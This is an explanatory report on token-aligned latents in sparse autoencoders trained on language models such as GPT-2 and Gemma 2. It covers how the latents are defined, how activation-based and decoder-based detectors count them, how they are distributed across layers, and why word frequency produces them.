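# Token-aligned latents in sparse autoencoders

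## What a token-aligned latent is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into learned units, called latents, that a person can understand. An SAE may have thousands of latents, or a million, but only a few are active at any moment. Some respond to a topic or a turn of phrase. Many respond to one word in its various spellings, such as "Snake", "SNAKE" and " snakes", and these are called token-aligned latents. Researchers disagree about whether a latent for "snake" corresponds to something the language model itself represents and uses, or is a by-product of how SAEs are trained.

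### Tokens and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words, and a language model receives only their index numbers. Strings that differ in any character are different tokens. For example, "snake", " snake" with a leading space, "Snake", " Snake", " snakes", " Snakes" and the fragment "nake" are all separate tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Tokens can include a leading space because tokenizers of this kind mark where a word begins. The index numbers don't show that " snake" is more closely related to "Snake" than to " porch", so the model has to learn this from text. Forms of one word that differ in case, leading space or inflection are called its surface variants.

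The model first looks up a learned list of numbers, the embedding, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the model's main channel of information, which every layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma-2-9B the vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 42 layers. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at " snake" comes to hold information about the sentence so far as well as the identity of the word. After the last layer, the model turns this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are its prediction of the token that follows " snake".

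### The sparse autoencoder

Such a vector is hard to read because most of its numbers don't stand for just one thing. In one explanation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once, but it makes single neurons respond to mixtures of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

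An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it takes an activation vector a and computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, takes the dot product of a with each row of the matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity σ, typically ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result f has one number per latent, and a latent fires when its number is above zero. In the second equation, the decoder, each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by how strongly its latent fires, then adds up the products and a bias to get â, the reconstruction of a. Each latent therefore has encoder weights that determine when it fires and decoder weights that determine what it adds to the reconstruction, and the two need not match.

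In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity loss, which adds up the latents' activations and is weighted by the constant λ. The penalty matters because an SAE usually has many more latents than the vector has numbers, so without some pressure to keep few latents active, there would be endless ways to rebuild the same vector. Other designs achieve sparsity differently. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the TopK form in *Position*, which drops the penalty and sets all but the K largest values to zero. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published SAEs for Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

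The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and their number is its width. The average number of latents active on one token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. One Gemma Scope SAE for layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, has a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 88, so for each token it rebuilds 3,584 numbers from about 88 active latents. Google's more recent public collection, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, includes dictionaries of up to a million latents.

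The loss has no term for words or meanings, or for what the model's later layers do with the vector. Because training does not use a latent's effects on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues measure those effects afterwards as an independent check.

### Latents, features and the definition

The word "feature" has caused confusion because papers use it differently. Bricken and colleagues apply it both to the meaningful directions they hope to find in a model and to the units their SAE learned. Peng and colleagues define a feature as a numerical value, which in an SAE is the activation of one latent, and use "concept" for the characteristic a person would recognise. Chanin and colleagues define a latent as a neuron in the hidden layer of an SAE, and a feature as an idealised, human-interpretable concept that the language model represents in its activations, which a latent may or may not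 capture. Their usage is better for this report because it leaves open whether token-aligned latents capture features.

The same glossary defines a token-aligned latent as one "which seems to roughly fire on variants of the same token", and gives the example of a "Snake" latent that may fire on "Snake", "SNAKE" and " snakes". This example is an illustration, not a measurement. The token-aligned latent that the paper examines closely is the one for "short".

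The definition needs both of its hedges, "seems" and "roughly". In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study nearly the same thing under the name "single-token feature". They define it as a latent whose activation is dominated by one vocabulary item and its morphological variants, and they set numerical thresholds for it. They also list examples from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. One latent responds to "Manhattan", "manhattan" and "MANHATTAN", which is as clear a case as the Snake illustration. The latent for "follow" also responds to "follows", "followed" and "following". The one for "triangle" also responds to "triangular", which is a different word. The strongest triggers of the "Parks" latent include "parking" and "Recreation", the latter presumably because American towns have a Parks and Recreation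 department. At some point in this series, "variants of the same token" stops being an accurate description, and researchers will disagree about where.

### What a dashboard shows

Researchers usually look at a latent through its dashboard, a page that summarizes what is known about it. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards for many published SAEs, has one for latent 68085 in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents, trained on layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The page starts with short labels written by other language models. GPT-4o mini described this latent as "mentions of snakes and related terms", while a Gemini model offered "snakebite, venom, serpentine arm". The page then lists the tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses, with a score for each. The promoted list begins with " snake", " Snake", "Snake", "snake", " snakes", " Snakes", the Spanish " serpiente", the fragment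 "nake", the Chinese character for snake, and " serpent". The page also gives the activation density, the share of tokens on which the latent fires, which is 0.003%, or about one token in 33,000. Finally, the dashboard shows text snippets, with shading to mark the tokens where the latent fired and how strongly.

The label, promoted tokens and density do not establish that this latent is token-aligned, although it looks like a typical example. A second latent shows why. Neuronpedia's page for latent 7508, from the narrower dictionary of 16,384 latents for the same layer of the same model, has almost the same labels and promoted tokens, with the same six spellings of "snake" at the top. But its density is 0.311%, about a hundred times higher. The site builds each dashboard from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens. If the densities refer to those prompts, the first latent fired on roughly a hundred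 tokens and the second on nearly ten thousand. Ordinary text does not contain the word "snake" once in every 320 tokens, so the second latent must also fire on many other tokens, perhaps on other animals, or perhaps weakly on unrelated text. Only the shaded snippets, including those where it fires weakly, can show which.

Three different kinds of latent could be called "the snake latent". A latent for the word fires on the token " snake" in "The snake slid under the porch". A latent that raises the model's prediction of " snake" fires on " venomous" in the unfinished sentence "She stepped on a venomous", before the word has appeared. A latent for the subject of snakes fires in "The cobra raised its hood", although no spelling of "snake" occurs there. This last kind is a conceptual latent, which responds to a meaning or function across different wordings. Google DeepMind (2024) gives an example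 in its introduction to Gemma Scope. A latent apparently related to idioms fires on "socks" in "knock their socks off", "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", three words with unrelated spellings.

The difference between firing on a word and predicting it comes from the two halves of the SAE. The encoder determines what activates a latent, and the decoder determines what the latent then adds. *Query Lens*, a method for interpreting latents, separately examines the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it promotes. The distinction applies even to spelling. Earlier work found latents tied to the first letter of the current token, while *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents tied to the first letter of the next token, which boost or suppress whole sets of tokens with the same initial.

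The promoted tokens on a dashboard are computed from the latent's decoder direction, and they are easy to misread. The method is the logit lens, which *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applied to SAEs. It multiplies the decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score the next token, and the promoted tokens are those with the highest scores. For a latent at layer 9 of 42, this ignores everything the remaining layers do. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 also use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A latent that only registers that the current token is " snake" may therefore have a direction close to the embedding of " snake", and so have " snake" at the top of its promoted list, without the model being about to write the word again. Bricken and colleagues warn that even in a one-layer model, where the method is most reliable, these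 scores could overstate a latent's effect, for instance if the latent fires only where other latents have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely.

The tail of the list can still be informative. For the snake latents, it contains translations and synonyms. For another latent, from a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the list on Neuronpedia starts with " Dashboard", "Dashboard", "dashboard" and " dashboard", then continues with " DASH", " Dash" and "Dash", which are similar in spelling but have little to do with the word's meaning. Neither tail shows what makes the latent fire.

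### What "real feature" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature by which to judge a latent. Elhage and colleagues say they could not find a satisfactory one, and work with three candidates: any function of the input, any property of the input that a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The word "snake" is a feature under the first two definitions, but whether it is one under the third depends on what a much larger network would do. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and say they are agnostic. It therefore helps to separate five things people may mean when they call a latent a real feature.

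The most modest claim is that the latent fires on what its label describes. Bricken and colleagues split this into specificity (when the latent is on, the thing in the label is usually there) and sensitivity (when the thing is there, the latent is usually on). Chanin and colleagues build on the same idea. They consider a latent interpretable if it behaves the way it appears to on reasonable inspection, and they test this by scoring it as a classifier. The result depends heavily on the label. A latent that fires on every spelling of "snake" and on nothing else is a perfect detector under the label "the word snake", but a poor one under "mentions of snakes and related terms", because it misses words like "cobra".

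A latent can have an accurate label even if the model doesn't use its direction. The SAE learns from activations, and Bricken and colleagues point out that its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in how the network functions. They also worried that more powerful methods of building dictionaries might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot access. To check whether the model uses a latent, researchers usually ablate it by setting its activation to zero, then run the rest of the model and see whether the output changes in a way that fits the label.

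A separate doubt, which applies more strongly to token-aligned latents than to any others, is whether the model learned the property or the SAE merely copied it from the input. The embedding puts the current token's identity in the residual stream from the start, so an SAE that recovers " snake" from an early layer may have recovered only the fact that the tokenizer supplied that entry. The embedding is itself learned, and so, certainly, is the grouping of " snake" with "Snake" and " snakes", since the tokenizer does not provide it, but this answers the doubt only for the grouping. The doubt also weakens an argument that works well for other latents. Bricken and colleagues count it in favour of a latent if a similar one appears in a second model trained from a different random start. This is much weaker evidence for a latent that detects a word, because both models received the same words.

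A token-aligned latent may represent a single feature or a combination of several. Bricken and colleagues describe features as a "basic set" of meaningful directions that can be combined into more complex ones, but a sum of directions is also a direction. Suppose a model represents the token " snake" by adding together a direction for reptiles, one for nouns and one for words that begin with "s". An SAE could reproduce the sum with three latents, or with one latent whose decoder direction is the sum. The single latent would fire on exactly the right token and reconstruct the activation just as well, so its dashboard would look excellent even though it combined three of the model's features.

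Finally, many people expect a feature to track meaning rather than spelling. One can test this with text that has one without the other. For a latent that seems to represent snakes, "snake oil" and the programmers' term "snake_case" contain the word but don't refer to the animal, while "the cobra raised its hood" refers to the animal without using the word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a cruder but fully automatic measure, the fraction of a latent's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens, and treats a high value as a sign that the latent relies on a small set of lexical triggers. Not everyone would consider such reliance a flaw. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that a natural-language description can capture, and the Neuronpedia label "mentions of the word 'snap' and related phrases" is such a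 description.

A latent can pass any of these tests and fail others. The idiom latent seems to track something beyond spelling, but it might miss half the idioms in a text, or the model might not use it. A latent that detects the word "snake" perfectly does not track meaning and may only copy the input, but the model could still depend on its direction, since a model needs information about which word it has just received. If removing that latent damages what the model writes about snakes, the model was using the direction, but this doesn't show whether the direction represents one feature or several.

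## How token-aligned latents are detected and counted

To count token-aligned latents, researchers need to turn the description "seems to roughly fire on variants of the same token" into a rule that a computer can apply. Cho and colleagues wrote two such rules and applied them to 3.9 million latents from public dictionaries for six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They group the dictionaries into three families by training method. The first combines Gemma Scope with an older set for GPT-2. The second is Llama Scope, which they use for the Llama and DeepSeek models. The third contains community dictionaries for two of the Gemma models, trained with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token.

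One rule, here called the activation detector, uses the tokens on which a latent fires. The other, the decoder detector, uses only the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The two rules give very different counts, and switching from one to the other changes several of the paper's main comparisons.

### Detection from activations

The activation detector starts from the 20 tokens on which a latent fired most strongly, as recorded on Neuronpedia. Its first measure is the gap ratio,

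gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values. The ratio is close to 1 when one token far outstrips the next, and 0 when the top two tie. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most common word fills, once the program has removed leading spaces and capitals. In practice the program also merges inflected forms with the same stem. Finally, the complete-word rule requires the strongest token to begin with the marker for a word boundary, which excludes fragments such as "nake". In the standard setting, a latent passes if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its strongest token is a complete word.

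An invented snake latent fires at 10.0 on " snake" and at 6.5 on its next-strongest token, " snakes". Its gap ratio is (10.0 − 6.5) / 10.0 = 0.35. If forms of "snake" fill 16 of the 20 places, and words like " serpent" fill the rest, its purity is 0.8 and it passes. An invented reptile latent fires at 8.0 on " lizard", at 7.6 on " crocodile" and a little less on " turtle" and " snake". Its gap ratio is 0.05. If " lizard" is the most common word, with 5 of the 20 places, its purity is 0.25, so it correctly fails both measures.

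Suppose the snake latent had fired at 10.0 on " snake" and at 9.6 on " Snake", with only forms of "snake" in all 20 places. Its purity would be 1.0, since that measure counts both spellings as the same word. But the gap ratio compares them as separate tokens, so it would be only 0.04, and the detector would reject the latent. By Chanin and colleagues' definition, this would be a better token-aligned latent than the one that passed, because it fires similarly on the variants.

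It is also unclear whether the same token can fill more than one of the 20 places. A purity of 0.6 requires 12 places to hold forms of one word, and very few words have 12 forms in a vocabulary, so repeats from different texts are presumably allowed. But then the two highest values would often come from the same token, such as " snake", and be almost equal, so the steadiest word detectors would fail the gap test. The gap ratio makes sense only if each token counts once, as the invented examples assume. The published sample latents don't resolve this, because a share of 20 places must be a multiple of 0.05, and Cho and colleagues list purities of 0.64, 0.73, 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.91. Only the "follow" latent, at 1.00, fits the formula as printed.

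### Detection from decoder directions

The activation detector finds almost no token-aligned latents in Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues say this is because its dictionaries were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, which changes the distribution of activations. They therefore compare families using a rule that doesn't require activations.

The decoder detector computes the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and each token embedding in the vocabulary. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The token with the highest cosine becomes the latent's target. The detector then computes a gap ratio from the two highest cosines and selects the latent if this ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and the highest cosine is above 0.2. It discards latents whose target is whitespace or a special token, and it doesn't use purity.

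If the invented snake latent has a cosine of 0.60 with " snake" and 0.54 with " Snake", its gap ratio is 0.10. Whether that is enough depends on the other latents in the layer. The embeddings of " snake" and " Snake" are likely to be similar because they are forms of one word, so a latent that represents the word in all its spellings will tend to have a low ratio. The rule therefore favours tokens without close variants, and the results support this. Matching detected latents by target token across two families of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B gave 474 pairs, of which 183 were for code and mathematics tokens such as "operatorname", "mathbf" and "createElement".

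The decoder detector also does not reliably distinguish latents that fire on a token from latents that predict it. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for input and output tokens, so either kind of latent can have a direction close to the token's embedding. One detected latent at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has the target "al", but Neuronpedia describes it as "the word et". It most likely fires on "et" and predicts "al", as in "et al."

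The paper describes the two detectors as consistent where both apply, because latents found from activations also tend to have decoder directions close to their token's embedding. This doesn't show that the detectors select the same latents, and in layer 0 of GPT-2 they can't. The activation detector finds 331 latents there, but with 24,576 latents in the layer, the decoder detector can select at most about 246.

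### How many there are

For GPT-2, the activation detector's count falls quickly as the thresholds rise. The table covers four threshold settings and gives both the share that Cho and colleagues report and the share of all the latents they searched.

| Gap ratio | Purity | Complete word required | Latents found | Reported share | Share of all 294,912 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
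| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The two shares differ by a factor of 12 because the paper divides a count from 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The paper states this convention, but a reader who sees the 1.48% figure will naturally take it as the share of all GPT-2's latents that are single-token. That share is about 0.12%, or one in 810. In layer 0 alone, 331 of the 24,576 latents are single-token, or 1.35%.

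With the other thresholds unchanged, the complete-word rule cuts the count from 4,227 to 364, a drop of 91%. Some of the latents it removes respond to fragments or punctuation, but it would also remove one whose strongest token is "Snake" without a leading space, as at the start of a line. A token may be a piece of a word, so a latent that fires only on "nake" is token-aligned as well. The 4,227 figure is therefore the better count of latents that respond to one token, since the 364 includes only those that respond to one whole word after a space.

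Cho and colleagues call their standard setting conservative, partly because its gap ratio threshold of 0.3 is well below 0.77, the 99th percentile for randomly generated activation profiles. But a lower threshold is easier to pass, so guarding against chance would require one above 0.77. If a total is split among 20 tokens at random, with every split equally likely, the gap ratio is 0.3 or more about a third of the time. The gap test alone is therefore a weak filter, and the method has to rely on purity and the complete-word rule to exclude the remaining chance results.

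The count also depends on the data. A newer export with only the top ten tokens per latent gave 164 latents at the same thresholds. Using seven tokens gave 171, and using five gave 219. The 364 comes from an older export and is reported as not directly comparable with the other counts. By these counts, whole-word latents for GPT-2 number in the hundreds, out of almost 300,000.

### Comparisons between models and families

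The paper reports that token-aligned latents become rarer in larger models, from 1.48% in GPT-2 to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. For layer 0 alone, it gives 1.35%, 0.50% and 0.01%. These percentages can't all come from one method. Gemma-2-2B's 0.47% is a total over 26 layers divided by the width of one layer, so with a single method it couldn't be smaller than the 0.50% for layer 0. The 0.50% matches the 82 latents that the decoder detector found in that layer, while GPT-2's 1.35% comes from the activation detector. The decoder detector found 76 latents in layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, or 0.46%, so the share in layer 0 barely changes between the two Gemma 2 models when both are measured the same way.

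The same problem affects the largest contrast in the paper, a 46-fold difference between Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope and Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. That figure comes from the activation detector, which recorded no gap ratio above 0.17 in Llama Scope, so no latent there could have passed a threshold of 0.3. The decoder detector selects 3,759 of 688,128 latents (0.55%) for Gemma-2-9B and 2,872 of 1,048,576 (0.27%) for Llama-3.1-8B, a twofold difference. Cho and colleagues treat the 46-fold figure as an upper bound and base their main claims about families on comparisons within one model.

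The decoder detector's own shares could be used instead, but only with care, because the rule keeps the top 1% of gap ratios in each layer, whatever the layer contains. The paper applies the rule to eight dictionaries of 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each trained with a different method. The rule could select at most about 164 latents from each dictionary, and six of them had between 150 and 162 token-aligned latents, or 0.92% to 0.99%. A wider dictionary of 65,536 latents had 654, where the limit is 655. The steady share of about 1% mostly reflects the threshold, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the activation function makes little difference. The counts for the other two dictionaries, 63 and 68, are more informative because over half of their candidates failed to reach a cosine of 0.2 or had an excluded target. Their decoder directions are evidently further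 from the embeddings.

### Which layers they are in

Of the 364 latents the activation detector finds in GPT-2, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues explain that layer 0 encodes the token's identity before attention brings in information from other positions. This explanation is plausible and has some support from *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), which reports that latents for single tokens are most common in early layers and latents for pairs of tokens in later ones.

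Still, 91% probably overstates the concentration. A separate analysis matched latents in neighbouring layers by decoder direction. The closest matches were overwhelmingly latents for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", whose descriptions at layers 5 and 6 mention the same name. The activation detector had found only two token-aligned latents in each of those layers, so it must have missed some, perhaps because activations there vary more with context, which distorts the gap ratio.

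The paper describes the concentration as specific to GPT-2, since no layer in Gemma-2-2B holds more than about 6% of the total. But the Gemma counts come from the decoder detector, which can't select more than 1% of any layer and so spreads its detections across layers. It can still show which layers have too few suitable latents to reach that limit. In Gemma-2-2B, the count falls from 157 in layer 2, close to the limit, to 51 in layer 19, and is 101 in the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the counts start near the limit of 328, fall to 53 by layer 8 and reach 1 in the last layer.

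Llama's embedding and output matrices are separate, which may explain why the late recovery is missing there. Liu and Deng (2026) tested this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by comparing latents with each matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in the first third of the model have encoder weights that match a cluster of input tokens, but almost none do in later layers. Latents whose decoder directions match a cluster of output tokens are nearly absent in early layers and make up more than half of the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses one matrix for both, the two measures are high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. So a token-aligned latent in Gemma's late layers may well predict a word, while one in its early layers is more likely to detect a word.

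### Geometry

The detected latents also have decoder directions that are slightly more similar to each other, which the activation detector didn't select for. In layer 0 of GPT-2, the average cosine between the decoder directions of two token-aligned latents is 0.103, against 0.022 for pairs of other latents. This is the 4.7-fold "tighter" clustering in the paper's abstract. Both groups are still widely spread, since these cosines correspond to angles of 84 and 89 degrees. The embeddings of whole words may share a small common component, which latents close to those embeddings would also have. The complete-word rule alone raises the ratio from 3.4 to 4.7, which fits this explanation.

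Cho and colleagues also estimate how many dimensions each group of directions effectively occupies, and get about 60 for token-aligned latents and 118 for the rest. This twofold difference is less stable than the paper suggests. In their comparison of thresholds, the ratio falls from 15 to 2 when the complete-word rule is added, then rises to 18 at the strictest setting, with no explanation for either change.

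Alignment with the embeddings is a stronger result. For latents found by the activation detector in GPT-2, the decoder direction has an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of the latent's strongest token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. Under the logit lens, the strongest token is also the most promoted one for 89% of token-aligned latents and 12% of the others. The encoder therefore responds to a word and the decoder adds something close to that word's embedding, which supports calling these latents word detectors. It also supports the suspicion that many of them copy the input, since nine in ten come from layer 0, where there is little to reconstruct besides the embedding.

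About 87% of all latents in GPT-2's layer 0 have no close match in layer 1, whereas most latents in later layers have one in the next layer. Token-aligned latents in layer 0 tend to have closer matches in layer 1 than other latents do. Their similarity to the nearest layer 1 latent is 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other latents.

### Which words get a latent

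Most token-aligned latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 belong to words of medium frequency. With tokens ranked from most to least common, 66.5% of these latents have a strongest token between ranks 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 26.7% of other latents. The thousand most common tokens account for 5.7% of token-aligned latents and 20.4% of other latents, while tokens beyond rank 10,000 account for 27.8% and 52.9%. The complete-word rule may explain part of the shortfall among rare tokens, if many rare tokens are word fragments.

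The 364 latents in GPT-2 comprise 138 for proper nouns, 87 for common verbs, 76 for concrete nouns, 41 for adjectives and 22 for function words like "the" or "of". But in a pooled set of 26,594 latents from all six models, content nouns account for 52% and proper nouns for only 8.4%. Cho and colleagues also looked for counterparts in Gemma by comparing the machine-written descriptions of latents, and found one for 87 of the 364 (24%). The rate was highest for proper nouns (33%) and lowest for function words (14%). These matches are stronger evidence that the descriptions are similar than that the latents are, since two latents can share a description and behave differently.

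### Where spelling shades into meaning

The eight sample latents in the paper all passed the standard thresholds, and several respond to more than one word. The "Egyptian" latent also fires on "Egyptians" and "egyptian", which are clearly surface variants, and on "Egypt", which shares five letters with "Egyptian" but names a country. One could equally say that this latent responds to a place and its people. The "sovereign" latent also fires on "sovereignty", which is an abstraction rather than a ruler, and the "climbing" latent also fires on "climber", which is a person rather than an action. Related words tend to look alike, so a test of spelling and a test of meaning would both accept these latents.

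The "Parks" latent is more useful because it also fires on "parking", which has a similar spelling, and on "Recreation", which has a related meaning. The latent is in layer 0. If Cho and colleagues are right that attention has not yet acted there, the latent must fire on "Recreation" because the embeddings of the two tokens are similar, not because "Parks and" came just before. Embeddings contain some of the model's information about words, so a latent that copies an embedding will copy some of that information too. With a purity of 0.64, "Parks" only just passed and would have failed at the strictest thresholds. "Egyptian", with a gap ratio of 0.44 and a purity of 0.79, would still have passed.

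Liu and Deng's definition gives much more weight to meaning. The ten tokens that a latent promotes most must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the latent's scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass all three tests. One such latent promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" along with its Korean, Thai and Lithuanian equivalents. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the latents without access to the results, its judgments largely matched the classification. But the percentages depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass each test by construction. The pattern across layers is more robust and hardly changes when they move the thresholds for the decoder directions.

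Other, less strict measures also give large shares. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* finds that 30% to 78% of its top-ranked latents have over half of their activation on 30 tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures the entropy of all the tokens on which a latent fires, rather than judging the latent by the 20 on which it fires most strongly.

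### Counts for newer dictionaries

The dictionaries in these studies are mostly for models from 2024 or earlier, and much larger collections now exist. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models and contains about 37 million latents, almost ten times as many as Cho and colleagues searched. Its developers present it as a toolkit for steering, evaluating and training models. When newer work does report counts, they are often not counts of token-aligned latents. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, count 2,916 interpretable latents in a standard TopK dictionary of 16,384 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They count a latent if it fires strongly enough in at least four contexts, so the total can include latents for both words and concepts.

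Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a recent census in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and drew 1,000 at random. A language model classified each latent after reading ten texts in which it fired strongly. A latent counted as high-level if one concept or function explained at least six of the ten texts and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation and programming terms. Only 17.2% of the sampled latents were high-level.

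Not all of the other 828 latents are token-aligned. Some follow a surface rule that involves no single word, such as a type of markup, and others had no recognisable pattern. A surface rule therefore explains at most about 83% of the latents, and this limit depends on how the judge treats mixed cases. To classify a latent as surface-level, the judge needed one rule that explained at least eight of the ten texts. If a latent like "Parks" fired on "Parks" in seven texts and on "Recreation" in the other three, no single word would explain enough of them, but the concept of public parks would explain all ten. This census would count the latent as high-level, although it is token-aligned by Cho and colleagues' standard.

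## Why word frequency and dictionary size produce them

An SAE's loss doesn't refer to words, yet many of its latents each follow a single word. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm propose that common words fill so many positions in the training text, and make up so much of each activation, that giving them their own latents is an efficient way to lower the loss.

### The frequency account

An SAE trains on one activation for each token position in its training text, and every position counts equally in the loss. A few common words fill a large share of those positions. Over a training run, a small error in reconstructing " the" therefore adds far more to the total loss than an equally small error on " snake".

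The account also requires an activation to depend mostly on its last token, because otherwise one direction couldn't rebuild " the" across millions of different sentences. Dooms and Wilhelm ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens through several models and compared the activation at the end of each prompt with the activations that single tokens produce when preceded only by the start-of-text marker. The closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a variant with different capitalization or spacing, more than 20% of the time in every model and layer they tested. This would almost never happen by chance, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Gemma 2B has about 256,000.

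In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation. The approximation is close only in squared distance, and Dooms and Wilhelm say that the model's predictions suffer when it runs on the approximated vectors. The part that comes from earlier context is therefore small but important for the model's predictions. The reconstruction loss gives this part little weight because it measures only squared distance.

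An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that in a training run of 300 million tokens, " the" occurs 15 million times and " snake" occurs 3,000 times. Suppose a word without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs, while a latent that reconstructs it perfectly adds a sparsity penalty of only 0.1 each time it fires. A latent for " the" then reduces the loss by 0.9 at each of 15 million positions, or 13.5 million in total, and a latent for " snake" reduces it by 2,700. Suppose a subtler property, such as sarcasm, also occurs 3,000 times but adds only 0.2 to the loss each time. A latent for sarcasm reduces the loss by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 each time, or 300 in total. It fires as often as the " snake" latent but reduces the loss by a ninth as much, because sarcasm makes up less of the activation.

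In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) give the general form of this calculation. If a feature is present at a fraction p of positions, and a single latent can reconstruct it with a sparsity penalty of λ, that latent lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). With N latents, the loss is therefore lowest when each of the N most frequent features gets one. The derivation assumes that feature directions are orthogonal and that each latent represents only one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

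A latent for " the" is therefore useful to the autoencoder whether or not any later layer uses its direction. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that such latents reflect the statistics of the training text more than the model's internal behaviour. Frequency alone doesn't show this, since the model may also rely heavily on the most frequent tokens.

### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Dooms and Wilhelm tested this explanation on the public GPT-2 dictionaries that Cho and colleagues later searched. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, they found about 2,000 short token sequences that may occur over a million times as often as others. If these sequences shape the dictionary, it should reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error for single tokens fell as their frequency rose.

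Common tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. Using fewer latents normally makes a reconstruction worse, so this suggests that the dictionary has directions specific to these tokens. This is only a correlation, and rare tokens could be harder to reconstruct for other reasons. For example, their embeddings could be unusual because the model seldom saw them in training. Error also fell with frequency for pairs of tokens, but less steeply. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that common pairs consist mostly of common tokens, which the dictionary already reconstructs well.

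They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in such dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These shares of all latents add up to more than 100%, so some latents must be in both groups. For instance, a latent for " the" would help reconstruct " the" on its own and the pair " of the".

*Tokenized SAEs* tested whether the single tokens that activate a layer 8 latent predict where it fires in longer text. In that layer, 76% of latents responded to at least one token presented on its own. For 39% of these latents, the token that activated them most strongly on its own matched their behaviour in longer text, and for 66% at least one of the activating tokens did. A footnote in the forum version makes clear that both figures are shares of the 76%, so they come to about 30% and 50% of the whole layer. The other 24% of the layer's latents responded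 to no short sequence, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe them as semantically more interesting.

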